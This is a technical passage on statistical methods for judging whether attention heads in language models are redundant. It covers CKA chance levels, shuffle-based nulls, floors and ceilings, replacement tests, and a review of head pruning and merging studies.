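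In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) also correct for having recorded only a sample of the neurons. This matters for brain recordings, where electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells, but has little use for an attention head, because all 64 dimensions are available.

Debiased CKA has limits that more tokens don't remove. Its expected numerator is 0 only if different tokens are independent, and tokens from the same document are not. Debiased CKA also doesn't account for picking the best of many scores, or for both heads processing the same text.

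### The best match among 10,296 pairs

A researcher looking for redundant heads usually scores every pair and reports the highest scores. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the highest of that many scores will be above the typical score even if all of them are due to chance.

How far the best score among many unrelated pairs exceeds the average chance score depends on the heads. If every head has 64 equally strong directions, each score averages over thousands of small terms and varies little. At 500 tokens, the calculated average chance score is 0.11, and the best of 10,296 unrelated pairs would score only about 0.12. If one direction dominates each head, CKA is nearly the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. The average chance score is then 0.002, but the best of 10,296 pairs would score about 0.03, some 15 times as high.

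One way to allow for the search is to divide the significance level by the number of pairs. But 0.05 divided by 10,296 is about 0.000005, and a permutation test needs more than 200,000 shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small. It is cheaper to build a null for the maximum itself:

1. Keep one copy of all 144 activation matrices as it is. Shuffle the rows of a second copy, using the same shuffle for every head.
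2. Score every pair of different heads across the two copies, and record the highest score.
3. Repeat 200 times, and compare the observed maximum with the 200 recorded maxima in the same way as for a single score.

Using one shuffle for all heads preserves the relations among them. If ten heads are nearly identical, their scores rise and fall together across shuffles, so they don't count as ten separate chances at a high score in the null distribution. Gröger and colleagues designed this procedure for two separate models, where it has the same guarantee as the test for one pair. When the procedure is adapted to compare heads within one model, the guarantee holds only approximately.

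The null has to include every step of the search. In a test with pairs of artificial models made of pure noise, the highest CKA between layers rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not stop the rise. If a study looks for each head's best match among the other 143, the null should be the best of 143 shuffled scores. If it also tries three indices and reports the highest, the null should take the highest across all three as well.

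### An objection to calibrating the maximum

The same procedure led to a dispute about whole models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that the highest similarity between any layer of a vision model and any layer of a language model grew with the language model's capability. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated that maximum, the correlation between capability and linear CKA dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for an index based on shared nearest neighbours hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

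Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove or reverse a trend. Layers with higher participation ratios have higher chance levels, and the threshold for a maximum tends to follow the highest chance level of any pair of layers. That pair may not have the highest observed score.

In a made-up example, the best pair in a small model scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.05, so the calibrated maximum is $0.25/0.95 \approx 0.26$. The best pair in a larger model scores 0.32, but another pair with many more dimensions raises the threshold to 0.12, so the calibrated maximum is $0.20/0.88 \approx 0.23$. Calibration reverses the order of the two models, even if the chance level of the larger model's best pair is tiny.

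The figures are rank correlations between language-model size and maximum CKA with vision models in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal for LLaMA-1 is striking but rests on only three model sizes, too few for any ranking to have an exact p-value below 1/6. The drop predicted for Pythia did not occur. The better-supported finding is that the threshold followed the largest chance level in all four families, closely enough to be forecast in three of them from each model's features alone. When the layers were fixed in advance, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in every family.

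Calibrating each pair first and then taking the maximum doesn't reliably fix the problem. For LLaMA-1, that order also reversed the trend, to −0.88, contrary to their own prediction. Debiased CKA was more stable. Calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06, as expected for an index with the same chance level for every pair. Gröger and colleagues, however, report that its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two analyses differ in several ways, including whether they pool the model families, but the contradiction is still hard to explain, because random pairing should produce a threshold well under 0.01 for debiased CKA with 1,024 examples.

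For heads, the objection matters whenever participation ratios differ widely. At 500 tokens, a few high-dimensional heads could raise the threshold for the maximum standard CKA score to near 0.12 under the null. A pair of low-dimensional heads with a score of 0.08 would then count as chance, although its own chance level is 0.003. Using debiased CKA in the search mostly avoids this because its mean and variance under shuffling are the same for all pairs, though low-dimensional heads still have a longer tail of high scores. Using more tokens also helps, since at 10,000 tokens the highest possible chance level is 0.0064, which is too small to reorder any scores of interest.

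### Shuffling documents instead of tokens

Shuffling single tokens assumes that tokens are exchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not. Two unrelated heads whose outputs drift slowly through each document can match by chance across whole documents.

Suppose 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents, and any two outputs of a head from the same document have a correlation of 0.3. For two unrelated heads, the products that go into $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ then have a within-document correlation of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Their sums have $1 + 99\times 0.09 \approx 10$ times the variance they would have with independent tokens, by the survey formula for clustered samples. With 64 equally strong dimensions, the CKA expected by chance works out to about 0.06. Shuffling single tokens breaks up the documents and gives a threshold of only 0.007, so these unrelated heads would almost always pass the test as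 similar. Debiased CKA has the same problem, since it also comes out well above 0.

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, which move whole groups or stay within them. For heads, there are at least three useful versions:

- *Shuffle whole documents.* Pair one head's outputs on a document with the other head's outputs on a different document, position by position. This preserves the drift within documents. It also preserves anything that both heads write because of position alone, so a score above this null reflects more than a shared response to position. The procedure needs the same positions from every document, which means drawing the positions once and not separately for each document.
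- *Shuffle tokens within each document.* This preserves the topic and style of the document in the null. A score above it shows that the heads agree about differences between tokens in the same text.
- *Shuffle only among occurrences of the same word.* This preserves everything that follows from the identity of the current token. A score above it shows that the heads respond to context in similar ways.

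Each version controls for one simple explanation of a high score, so running all of them on a notable pair is an easy way to learn what the similarity consists of. The last version works only for words that occur many times in the sample. The last two still break up runs of neighbouring tokens, so their thresholds can be somewhat too low.

### Why independence is too weak a null

Even the restricted shuffles compare the heads with a situation that never arises in a real model. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and later layers read a stream that contains most of what earlier layers read. Two heads with random weights would still have related outputs, because tokens with similar vectors in the stream tend to have similar vectors after any linear map.

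In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show how strong this effect can be in image networks. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. The first-layer CKA between the two was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between a trained ResNet-18 and a copy fine-tuned on new images, though these should have much more in common. This test used only 20 images, so chance may have contributed. But in a larger test on 10,000 images, CKA in the third and fourth blocks was never significantly higher between networks trained on two different image collections than between networks with random weights.

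A calculation gives the size of the effect for attention heads. Take two heads with the same attention pattern and independent random value weights, and output matrices that preserve lengths. Both heads then apply random maps to the same attention-weighted average of the stream. If this average has participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ and the heads have dimension 64, the expected CKA with unlimited tokens is about

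$$\frac{64}{65 + \mathrm{PR}}$$

If the variance of the average were spread equally over all 768 dimensions, heads with random weights would have a CKA of 0.08. With a participation ratio of 60 they would have a CKA of 0.51, and with 20, 0.75. Since real streams concentrate their variance in few directions, a CKA of 0.7 between two heads that attend to the same tokens may be no higher than random weights would produce. Adding tokens does not lower this baseline. A score at the baseline would still be highly significant in a permutation test, and correctly so, because the outputs are related.

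A simulation by Gröger and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They passed random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of 0. By the same calculation, linear maps would give this result only if the input had far more effective dimensions than the outputs. That may have been true of their artificial inputs, but it can't safely be assumed of a residual stream.

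### Stronger references

The simplest reference with shared input is an untrained model, which has the same architecture with its initial random weights and runs on the same text. It shows how much similarity the architecture and the text produce without training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a mathematical version of this control for attention patterns. They proved that the raw attention scores of two heads with random query and key weights are uncorrelated, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the expected square of either. This holds before the softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one. If the random weights are small, all scores are near 0 and the softmax makes both patterns almost uniform, so two untrained heads can have very similar patterns even though their raw scores are uncorrelated.

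Attention in an untrained model is nearly uniform, so every head in a layer applies its own random map to the same running average of the text. The CKA between their outputs could easily be higher than between those of trained heads. A high baseline is useful to know about, but the untrained model also has a different residual stream from the trained one, so the comparison changes both the heads and their input. Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, as Cui and colleagues did in one of their controls, at least keeps the distribution of the weights.

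*Random value and output weights on the real input.* This reference changes only what the heads write:

1. Run the trained model and record the normalised input to each head's layer.
2. Average the input with the head's real attention pattern, which gives one 768-dimensional vector per token.
3. Apply a random rotation to these vectors, and then the head's own value and output matrices. The rotation makes the head read random directions of the stream, while its weights keep their singular values.
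4. Do the same for the other head with an independent rotation, compute the CKA, and repeat 200 times.

The resulting scores show how similar two heads would be if they kept their attention patterns but picked up unrelated information. If a pair's actual CKA is higher than nearly all of these scores, the two heads' value and output weights have something in common.

*Regressing out the input.* Cui and colleagues subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the input's Gram matrix predicts. If $K_0$ is the Gram matrix of the centred input, they replace $K$ with

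$$K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K, K_0\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean the sum of entry-by-entry products. They do the same for $L$. The results can have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so they set those to zero and rescale before computing CKA. In the demonstration with 20 images, the corrected score was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which puts the two pairs in the expected order.

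Linear CKA is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices. Without the eigenvalue step, the correction therefore reduces to the formula for a partial correlation. If $s$ is the CKA between the heads, and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are their CKAs with the input, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - s_X s_Y}{\sqrt{(1-s_X^2)(1-s_Y^2)}}$$

If two heads have a CKA of 0.6 with each other and 0.7 each with the stream, their corrected score is $0.11/0.51 \approx 0.22$. If their CKA with each other were 0.49, the input would account for all of their similarity. The formula uses only three ordinary CKA scores.

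For heads in the same layer, the input is the normalised stream they share. The choice is less clear for heads in different layers. Cui and colleagues normally use the input of the whole network. Using the previous layer instead detected similar networks better in deep layers, but it discards everything that earlier layers computed.

Their evidence for the correction is strongest when the comparisons use different data. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and compared each copy with the original on text in its own language. CKA should have been higher for languages more like English, but its rank correlation with language similarity was −0.23. The correction raised it to 0.72. They also tested, on a single image collection, whether similar networks have similar accuracy on distorted images. There the correction raised the correlation only from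 0.139 to 0.145. They expect CKA and the corrected version to lead to similar conclusions when all comparisons use the same data. For attention heads compared on one fixed text, the correction may therefore change the level of the scores more than their order.

Correcting for input similarity can also remove too much. Two heads that copy the main structure of the residual stream to the same place duplicate each other, even though that structure came from the input. The correction is therefore much more useful for testing whether training gave two heads the same function than for testing whether the model needs both outputs.

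A pair's score can also be compared with the scores of other pairs of trained heads from the same model. For heads 5.3 and 5.7, a simple set of comparisons pairs head 5.3 with head 7 of each of the other 11 layers. Head numbers have no meaning across layers, so this choice doesn't depend on how similar the heads are. But heads 5.3 and 5.7 receive the same input, while heads in different layers don't, and 11 comparisons can't give a p-value below 1/12. Ranking a within-layer pair among all 792 within-layer pairs in GPT-2 small (66 per layer) avoids both problems.

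### Ceilings

A floor shows how high a score can be without a relationship of interest. To judge whether 0.6 is high, it also helps to know what two heads with the same function would score. In principle this ceiling is 1, because a head in a model run without dropout produces identical outputs each time it processes the same tokens.

Comparing one head on two samples of tokens is less simple than it sounds. CKA needs the same tokens in both matrices. One alternative is to compare the covariance matrices. For a single head, both samples use the same axes, so the quantity

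$$\frac{\langle X_1^{\mathsf T}X_1,\ X_2^{\mathsf T}X_2\rangle}{\lVert X_1^{\mathsf T}X_1\rVert_F\,\lVert X_2^{\mathsf T}X_2\rVert_F}$$

is 1 if the head uses the same directions to the same relative extent in both samples. A low value means that the head behaves differently on the two texts, and a CKA from either one would then be a poor description of the head in general. The other alternative is to score all pairs of heads on two separate halves of the documents and correlate the two lists. If the correlation is 0.9, no other index or model can be expected to agree with these scores much better than that.

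Heads from separate training runs give a more demanding ceiling. When two runs differ only in their random starting point, their heads presumably do much the same work overall, so the similarity of matched heads indicates what score to expect in practice from heads with the same function. Bali and colleagues have the most extensive data, covering 26 architectures, though with only five runs each for models the size of GPT-2 small. Their figures are cosines between attention patterns, so they can't be used as ceilings for the CKA of outputs. But they do suggest that one ceiling for a whole model would be wrong, because middle-layer heads, which also resembled the other heads in their own layer least, were the hardest to match across runs.

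Training choices also change the ceiling. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable across runs and left performance nearly unchanged. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other run, not just its own, raised the scores slightly. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the larger pool of candidates, which is another instance of the selection effect.

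Their cosines would also benefit from a floor. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can only attend to itself, so even very different patterns overlap. Suppose one head attends only to the current token and another spreads its attention equally over the current and all earlier tokens. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine between the two patterns works out to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}}$$

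which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. A stability of 0.70 could therefore be close to the floor for short prompts and far above it for long ones. The falling floor may also explain part of their finding that stability decreases with prompt length.

They report that the residual stream is more stable across runs than the heads are. But they measure the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, so the two scores have different floors, and the shared text probably contributes a lot to the stream's CKA.

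The same design with CKA would give a ceiling for outputs. For each head in one run, we would find the highest CKA with any head in the same layer of another run, on the same tokens, and then take the median over the heads of that layer. This may not require new training, because earlier projects trained Pythia models from nine random seeds and GPT-style models from five. The ceiling is a benchmark and not a strict limit, because two heads in one model can score higher than matched heads across runs, which would be a strong sign of duplication.

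### Placing one score between floor and ceiling

The table shows how a report could present a single pair of heads. The numbers are invented for an example in which two heads from one layer of a GPT-2-sized model are compared on 10,000 tokens from 1,000 documents.

| Quantity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Chance level from participation ratios of 18 and 25 | 0.002 |
| Document shuffle, 95% threshold | 0.03 |
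| Document shuffle, 95% threshold for the best of 10,296 pairs | 0.06 |
| Random value and output weights, median and 95th percentile | 0.41, 0.47 |
| All 792 within-layer pairs, median and 95th percentile | 0.22, 0.55 |
| **Observed score, with a 95% interval from resampling documents** | **0.62 (0.59 to 0.65)** |
| Matched heads in another training run, median for this layer | 0.80 |

The position of the score between a floor and a ceiling is

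$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The pair is $0.618/0.798 \approx 77\%$ of the way to the ceiling if the floor is the chance level, and $0.15/0.33 \approx 45\%$ of the way if the floor is the 95th percentile for random weights. The second figure is more relevant to a claim that training gave the two heads similar functions. The report should name the floor and the ceiling next to the percentage, because the percentage can't be interpreted without them.

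Besides the details that any similarity score needs, such as the text and the estimator, the report should give:

- debiased CKA beside the standard score if there are fewer than a few thousand tokens;
- what the shuffles moved (tokens, documents or occurrences of a word), how many shuffles there were, and the p-value;
- how many pairs, layers, texts and indices the search covered before this pair was chosen;
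- how the random weights were generated, and which input was used for any regression;
- for a ceiling from other runs, the number of runs and the number of candidate heads for each match.

If the floor for random weights is close to the ceiling, the index can't separate meaningful similarity from the effect of shared input on that text. Trying a different text, the corrected score or a direct replacement test is then more useful than comparing CKA values more finely. If a pair scores below the floor for random weights but above the document shuffle, the outputs are related, but no more than those of two heads with random weights reading the same stream.

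## Testing whether heads with similar outputs can replace each other

To call a head redundant is to predict that the model would work about as well without it. Similarity scores are only indirect evidence for that prediction, so it must be tested separately. A workable definition is that head B is redundant given head A if some simple function of A's output can replace B's output with little increase in the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token). Under this definition, A may be able to replace B even if B cannot replace A. Whether B counts as redundant also depends on the text, on which functions count as simple, and on how large an increase counts as little.

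*HydraHead* (2026), which selects heads that can run on a more efficient form of attention, argues that only replacing a head's output separates the heads a model depends on from "correlated bystanders". Observing heads isn't enough because a head can attend strongly to the right token and have its contribution overridden later, or attend diffusely and still carry the crucial signal in its output.

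### The replacement test in steps

1. Choose A and B. A must be in the same layer as B or an earlier one, because the model needs A's output by the time it reaches B's layer.
2. Split the text by document into a fitting set and a test set. If a search over similarity scores suggested the pair, run that search on a third set.
3. On the fitting set, record the pre-projection outputs $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ and subtract their means. Find the 64 × 64 matrix $T$ that minimises $\lVert Z_B - Z_A T\rVert_F^2$.
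4. Run the model on the test set. At every token, replace B's output with the prediction $Z_A T W_O^B$ plus B's mean output, let all later layers recompute, and record the loss $L_{A\to B}$.
5. Run it again with B's output fixed at its mean from the fitting set. This is mean ablation, and it gives $L_{\text{mean}}$.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with about 20 random source heads from A's layer, fitting a new map for each. If the layer has fewer heads, use all of them.
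7. Resample documents to get error bars, and test the other direction if the order of the layers allows it.

With $L_0$ for the unaltered model's loss, a convenient summary is

$$\text{replacement score} = 1 - \frac{L_{A\to B} - L_0}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_0}$$

The score is 1 if the substitution leaves the loss unchanged, 0 if it raises the loss as much as mean ablation does, and negative if it raises the loss more. In an invented example, the normal loss is 3.200, mean ablation raises it to 3.230, and the substitute from A raises it to 3.206. The score is $1 - 0.006/0.030 = 0.8$. If substitutes from random sources typically raise the loss to 3.215, their score is 0.5.

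Step 3 can use pre-projection outputs even though redundancy concerns what reaches the residual stream. Least squares fits each target column separately, so fitting B's head output directly would give the same prediction, $Z_A T W_O^B$.

If both heads are in the same layer, a successful test also shows how to delete B. The layer adds $Z_A W_O^A$ for head A and would now add $Z_A T W_O^B$ in place of B, and these combine into

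$$Z_A\left(W_O^A + T\,W_O^B\right)$$

When heads A and B are in the same layer, the fitted map merges into A's block of the output matrix and its constants go into the bias, so the model no longer has to compute B. The map can't be merged this way when A is in an earlier layer, because the model would have to carry A's output forward to B's layer.

### What the controls rule out

If fixing B's output at its mean (mean ablation) hardly changes the loss, B is dispensable on the text being tested, and almost any source will seem to replace it. The replacement score is then a ratio of two tiny numbers, so the raw losses are more informative. Setting B to zero is a worse control because it also removes the constant part of B's output, which a bias could supply. Using the resulting loss in place of $L_{\text{mean}}$ makes the baseline too high and makes every substitute look better than it is.

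Random source heads serve as a baseline for A, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and any of them may predict B fairly well. If A scores 0.80 and random heads score 0.78, B may still be safe to delete, but the result is not evidence of a special relationship between A and B.

Later heads can also compensate for a change. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative name movers suppress the right name less once the name movers are removed. A small increase in loss may therefore mean that later heads adjusted, not that A wrote what B used to write. *HydraHead* avoids this by holding all the other components at their values from the normal run while it replaces one head's output. But this also excludes the effects B normally has through later components. The run in which later layers recompute is the relevant one for deciding whether B can be deleted.

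Substitutions that work one pair at a time may not work together. If head A can replace head B and B can replace A, only one of the two can be deleted. A plan to delete twenty heads needs to be tested with all twenty substitutions made at once.

### Similarity scores as predictions about the test

Most of the indices correspond to a particular kind of substitute. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred outputs of A and B, let $r = \lVert X\rVert_F/\lVert Y\rVert_F$, and let $c$ be the cosine between $X$ and $Y$ as long vectors. The best substitute of each kind explains the following share of B's variance:

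| Substitute for B's output | Share of B's variance explained |
|---|---|
| A's output, unchanged | $2rc - r^2$ |
| A's output times one constant | $c^2$ |
| A's output, rotated and scaled | $\mathrm{NBS}^2$ |
| Any linear function of A's output | $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$ |

Each row allows everything in the rows above it, so the share of variance explained never falls from one row to the next. A Bures similarity of 0.9 therefore guarantees that a linear map from either head explains at least 81% of the other's variance. CKA has no row, but the bounds of Harvey and colleagues imply that a CKA of 0.5 between heads of rank 64 guarantees only that a linear map explains at least $0.5/64$ of the variance, which is less than 1%.

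A substitute can reproduce most of a head's variance and still raise the loss a lot. For small errors, the increase is roughly the error variance in each direction multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that direction, summed over directions. In the earlier calculation, two heads share one signal that carries 80% of their variance, but each also has 19 weak signals unrelated to the other's, and their CKA is 0.997. The best linear substitute reproduces the strong signal and misses the rest. If the loss is equally sensitive to every direction, the replacement score is 0.8. If it is 20 times as sensitive to the weak directions, mean ablation raises the loss by $0.8 + 20\times 0.2 = 4.8$ units and replacement raises it by 4, so the score is 0.17.

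A low CKA doesn't rule out success either, for at least three reasons that small calculations make clear:

- *One head may contain the other.* Suppose A writes 20 equally strong signals and B writes just one of them. Their CKA is 0.22, yet a linear map from A reproduces B exactly. In the other direction, B explains 5% of A.
- *Several heads together may do what no single head can.* Suppose B writes five equally strong signals, and each of five other heads writes one of these among 19 signals of its own. Each of the five has a CKA of 0.1 with B and explains 20% of it. Together they explain all of it.
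- *The difference may not matter.* If two heads share 19 weak signals but have unrelated strong ones, CKA is 0.003. If the loss ignores B's strong signal, A can still replace B perfectly.

### Predicting heads from other heads

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* is the most extensive study of whether one head's vectors predict another's, though it compared keys, queries and values rather than head outputs. It fitted linear maps between pairs of heads in Llama-3.1 8B, using about 30,000 tokens from 150 passages of web text. In 75% of pairs, a single source head explained more than half of the variance in the other head's keys, and the median variance explained was 57%. The exact level is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the median as about 50%, and an appendix lists averages below 30% for links between key vectors.

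The paper mentions no held-out data for these figures, so overfitting may have inflated them. The inflation is probably modest, since five source heads supply 640 predictors, and 640 random predictors would explain only about 2% of the variance over 30,000 independent tokens. It is likely to be larger than 2% because tokens from the same passage are correlated.

The baseline was the same architecture before training, where a single head explained less than 5% of another's keys on average. This is close to the $128/4096 \approx 3\%$ expected from a head with 128 random dimensions if inputs spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. But if inputs spread equally over only 256 dimensions, the same random weights would explain 50%. Because an untrained model also has a different residual stream, the comparison doesn't establish that training aligned the heads.

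The study has separate evidence that keys align. In checkpoints of OLMo-2, the key matrices within a layer shared more directions as training went on, while the value matrices shared almost none throughout.

The replacement experiment rebuilt half of the stored key and value heads from the other half. The selection procedure keeps only links above a threshold in $R^2$ and makes sure that every rebuilt head has several sources that are not themselves rebuilt, which avoids the problem of two heads replacing each other. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell in all three models:

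| Model | Unaltered | Half of key and value heads rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.7% | 45.8% |

These averages understate the damage because a model could get a good part of each score by guessing. On Winogrande, where every question has two options, Llama fell from 73.9% to 61.4%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

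Keys were easier to replace than values. On a set of maths tests, an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B averaged 36.8% unaltered, 34.8% with half of its keys rebuilt, 32.5% with half of its values rebuilt, and 30.0% with both. Accuracy also depended heavily on the text used to fit the maps that rebuilt the keys and values. On the HumanEval programming problems, the unaltered model scored 58.4%, compared with 39.6% using maps fitted on HumanEval itself, 20.1% using maps fitted on maths problems, and 12.8% using maps fitted on psychology questions. On psychology questions, the psychology maps lowered accuracy only from 57.5% to 57.4%.

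This is evidence that heads can partly replace each other, but the experiment had no mean-ablation control and did not test random source heads. It is also an easier test than replacing a head's output, because a rebuilt head still computes its own queries and attends separately.

Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *STAT*, came closer to replacing outputs. Their method removes attention heads and MLP neurons from a trained model without any further training. For heads it has two steps:

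1. Write all the pre-projection outputs of each head as one long column. A pivoted QR factorisation, which picks out the columns that best account for the rest, selects the heads to keep.
2. Fit the outputs of the dropped heads as a linear function of the outputs of all the kept heads, and merge the fitted map into the layer's output matrix.

The second step uses the same kind of linear map as the replacement test, but with many sources for each target. Flynn and colleagues used 256 passages of 4,096 tokens for fitting and cut Llama-2 7B from 6.74 to 6.30 billion parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 5.12 to 5.62 on Wikipedia text. It rose to 6.43 when they cut the model to 5.87 billion parameters. Calculated from these perplexities, the loss increased by 0.09 and 0.23, respectively.

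Those figures combine the removal of heads and neurons, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the heads. They also don't test whether similar heads make good substitutes, since the method uses no similarity index. The first step compares heads coordinate by coordinate, but each head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. Jin and colleagues found that the value vectors of different heads in LLaMA2-7B are almost orthogonal in these coordinates. If the columns are nearly orthogonal too, pivoted QR mostly keeps the heads with the largest outputs. The selection may therefore be closer to pruning by output size than to finding duplicates, with the regression doing the replacing. Both steps seem to contribute, because the pruned model needed both to keep its full accuracy in the ablation experiment.

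### CKA in the Differential Transformer

Kong and colleagues are among the few to have computed CKA between the pre-projection outputs of single heads. They trained a Differential Transformer with 0.4 billion parameters and compared it with a standard one. They present their CKA results as heat maps without numerical values or a chance level, and they did not test whether heads could replace each other. The lower CKA in the Differential Transformer therefore shows that its heads' outputs are less alike, but it does not show that the standard model could do without any of its heads.

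The Differential Transformer also has half as many heads as the standard model, each twice as wide. Kong and colleagues checked whether this explained the difference by training a standard model with fewer, wider heads. Its attention patterns were no more varied than those of the original standard model. However, this control covers only the cosine distance between attention patterns, not CKA. Greater width probably raises CKA, which would work against their finding. By the earlier calculation for random value weights, two heads that attend alike to an input with a participation ratio of 60 have an expected CKA of 0.51 with 64 dimensions and 0.68 with 128.

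The before-and-after maps for DEX, their add-on for pretrained models, are harder to interpret. DEX changes a selected head's pre-projection output $O$ to

$$O' = O\,(I - \lambda W_D)$$

where $W_D$ is a learned matrix and $\lambda$ a learned number. This is a linear map of one head's own output. If it is invertible, $O'$ carries exactly the same information as $O$, CCA with any other head stays the same, and the output matrix that follows could undo the change completely. CKA can still fall, because the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. Part of the drop may therefore come from reweighting and not from greater diversity between heads.

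Training with DEX also updates the key, value and output weights, so the heads may really have changed what they compute. Two measurements that need little compute would help to settle this: CKA on the outputs after projection, and CKA in a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data without DEX. Kong and colleagues trained such copies for their accuracy comparisons, but in their CKA maps they compared DEX only with the original model.

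### Fusing and merging heads

Compression methods test replaceability more directly, but most of them retrain the model afterwards. Good performance after retraining shows that the model can learn to perform well with fewer heads, but it doesn't establish that the heads were duplicates beforehand.

*DHA* (2024) proposes Decoupled-Head Attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values, with separate groupings for keys and for values in each layer. The paper uses CKA to argue that many heads are redundant, but it compares their key and value weight matrices, not their outputs. The method learns which heads to combine from a fusion loss, not from CKA, then gradually blends their parameters. After retraining with 0.25% of the original pretraining budget, the fused models kept 97.6% of the original performance while storing 75% less for keys and values. The main baseline, ordinary grouped-query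 attention, learned more slowly.

*DHA* finds value heads more redundant than key heads, whereas the linear-prediction study finds keys much easier to replace than values. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first comes from weights and the second from activations, in different models. But the disagreement is a good reason to test whether heads with similar weights have replaceable outputs rather than assume it.

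Jin and colleagues come closest to a random-partner control in tests of their merging method on two models. They measured the similarity between two heads as the cosine or distance between their keys or values after the rotation that best aligned them, without a chance level for comparison. In one condition they merged adjacent heads without rotation, and in another they rotated them into alignment first. Adjacent heads are effectively random partners because head numbers are arbitrary. In the remaining conditions, they grouped heads by similarity and then rotated them into alignment. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks for the version based on distance.

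| Model and remaining key and value heads | Adjacent, not rotated | Adjacent, rotated | Grouped by similar keys | Grouped by similar values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 16 of 32 | 84.6% | 86.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 8 of 32 | 81.7% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 4 of 32 | 77.0% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 8 of 16 | 65.0% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 4 of 16 | 59.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.7% |

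Aligning heads by rotation improved accuracy by 1.6 to 5.8 points. Choosing partners with similar values changed accuracy by a further −0.1 to 0.6 points, and choosing partners with similar keys never helped noticeably. Jin and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated during the transformation could explain the cases where similarity didn't help. Alternatively, retraining may repair most of the damage from a poor choice of partners. Either way, the experiment is evidence against assuming that highly similar heads are good candidates for merging.

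*More Value per Key* (2026) merges key heads in pairs but keeps all the value heads. It aims to keep the attention logits (the raw scores that become attention weights) close to the original model's for every query that used either key. Keys affect the model only through these logits, so this criterion reflects what the keys do more closely than their similarity to each other does.

Heads can also be interchangeable for one purpose and not for another. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up the processing of long texts by using a few representative heads to estimate which parts of the text matter to all heads. On a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, one representative was enough for all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four. But the representatives replace only the estimate of where to look, so these results apply to attention scores, not outputs.

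The head-level evidence compares as follows.

| Study | What it compared | Reference | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear Predictability* | Keys, queries and values, by regression | Untrained model | Half of key and value heads, no retraining |
| Flynn and colleagues | Pre-projection outputs, by regression | Other pruning methods | Heads and neurons together, no retraining |
| Kong and colleagues | Pre-projection outputs, by CKA | Standard Transformer, or the model before DEX | None |
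| *DHA* | Key and value weights, by CKA | Grouped-query attention | Fusion with retraining |
| Jin and colleagues | Keys and values, by cosine or distance after rotation | Adjacent heads | Merging with retraining |

None of these studies measured CKA between head outputs and then tested whether high-scoring pairs could replace each other. The experiment would be easy to run on GPT-2 small.

### Evidence from whole layers

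Researchers have linked CKA to removal more often for layers than for heads. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) computed linear CKA between the layers of BERT and XLNet and found that neighbouring layers were very similar. Their best-known figure, that 85% of neurons are redundant, comes from a separate analysis of correlations between neurons. They also found that a classifier for a specific task could do without at least 92% of the neurons. That result shows how much of the information a task needs, not whether the network could still compute its representations without those neurons.

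*MPruner* (2024) groups consecutive layers with high CKA into clusters and prunes within each cluster. It reports up to 50% fewer parameters in convolutional and transformer models with little or no loss of accuracy. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity, CKA and an index based on shared nearest neighbours to find blocks of similar layers. Without retraining, they removed up to 40% of the transformer layers and kept over 95% of the models' predictive performance. They also trained small networks to imitate the whole stack of layers, which made the models 95% to 98% smaller without considerable loss on the tasks they tested.

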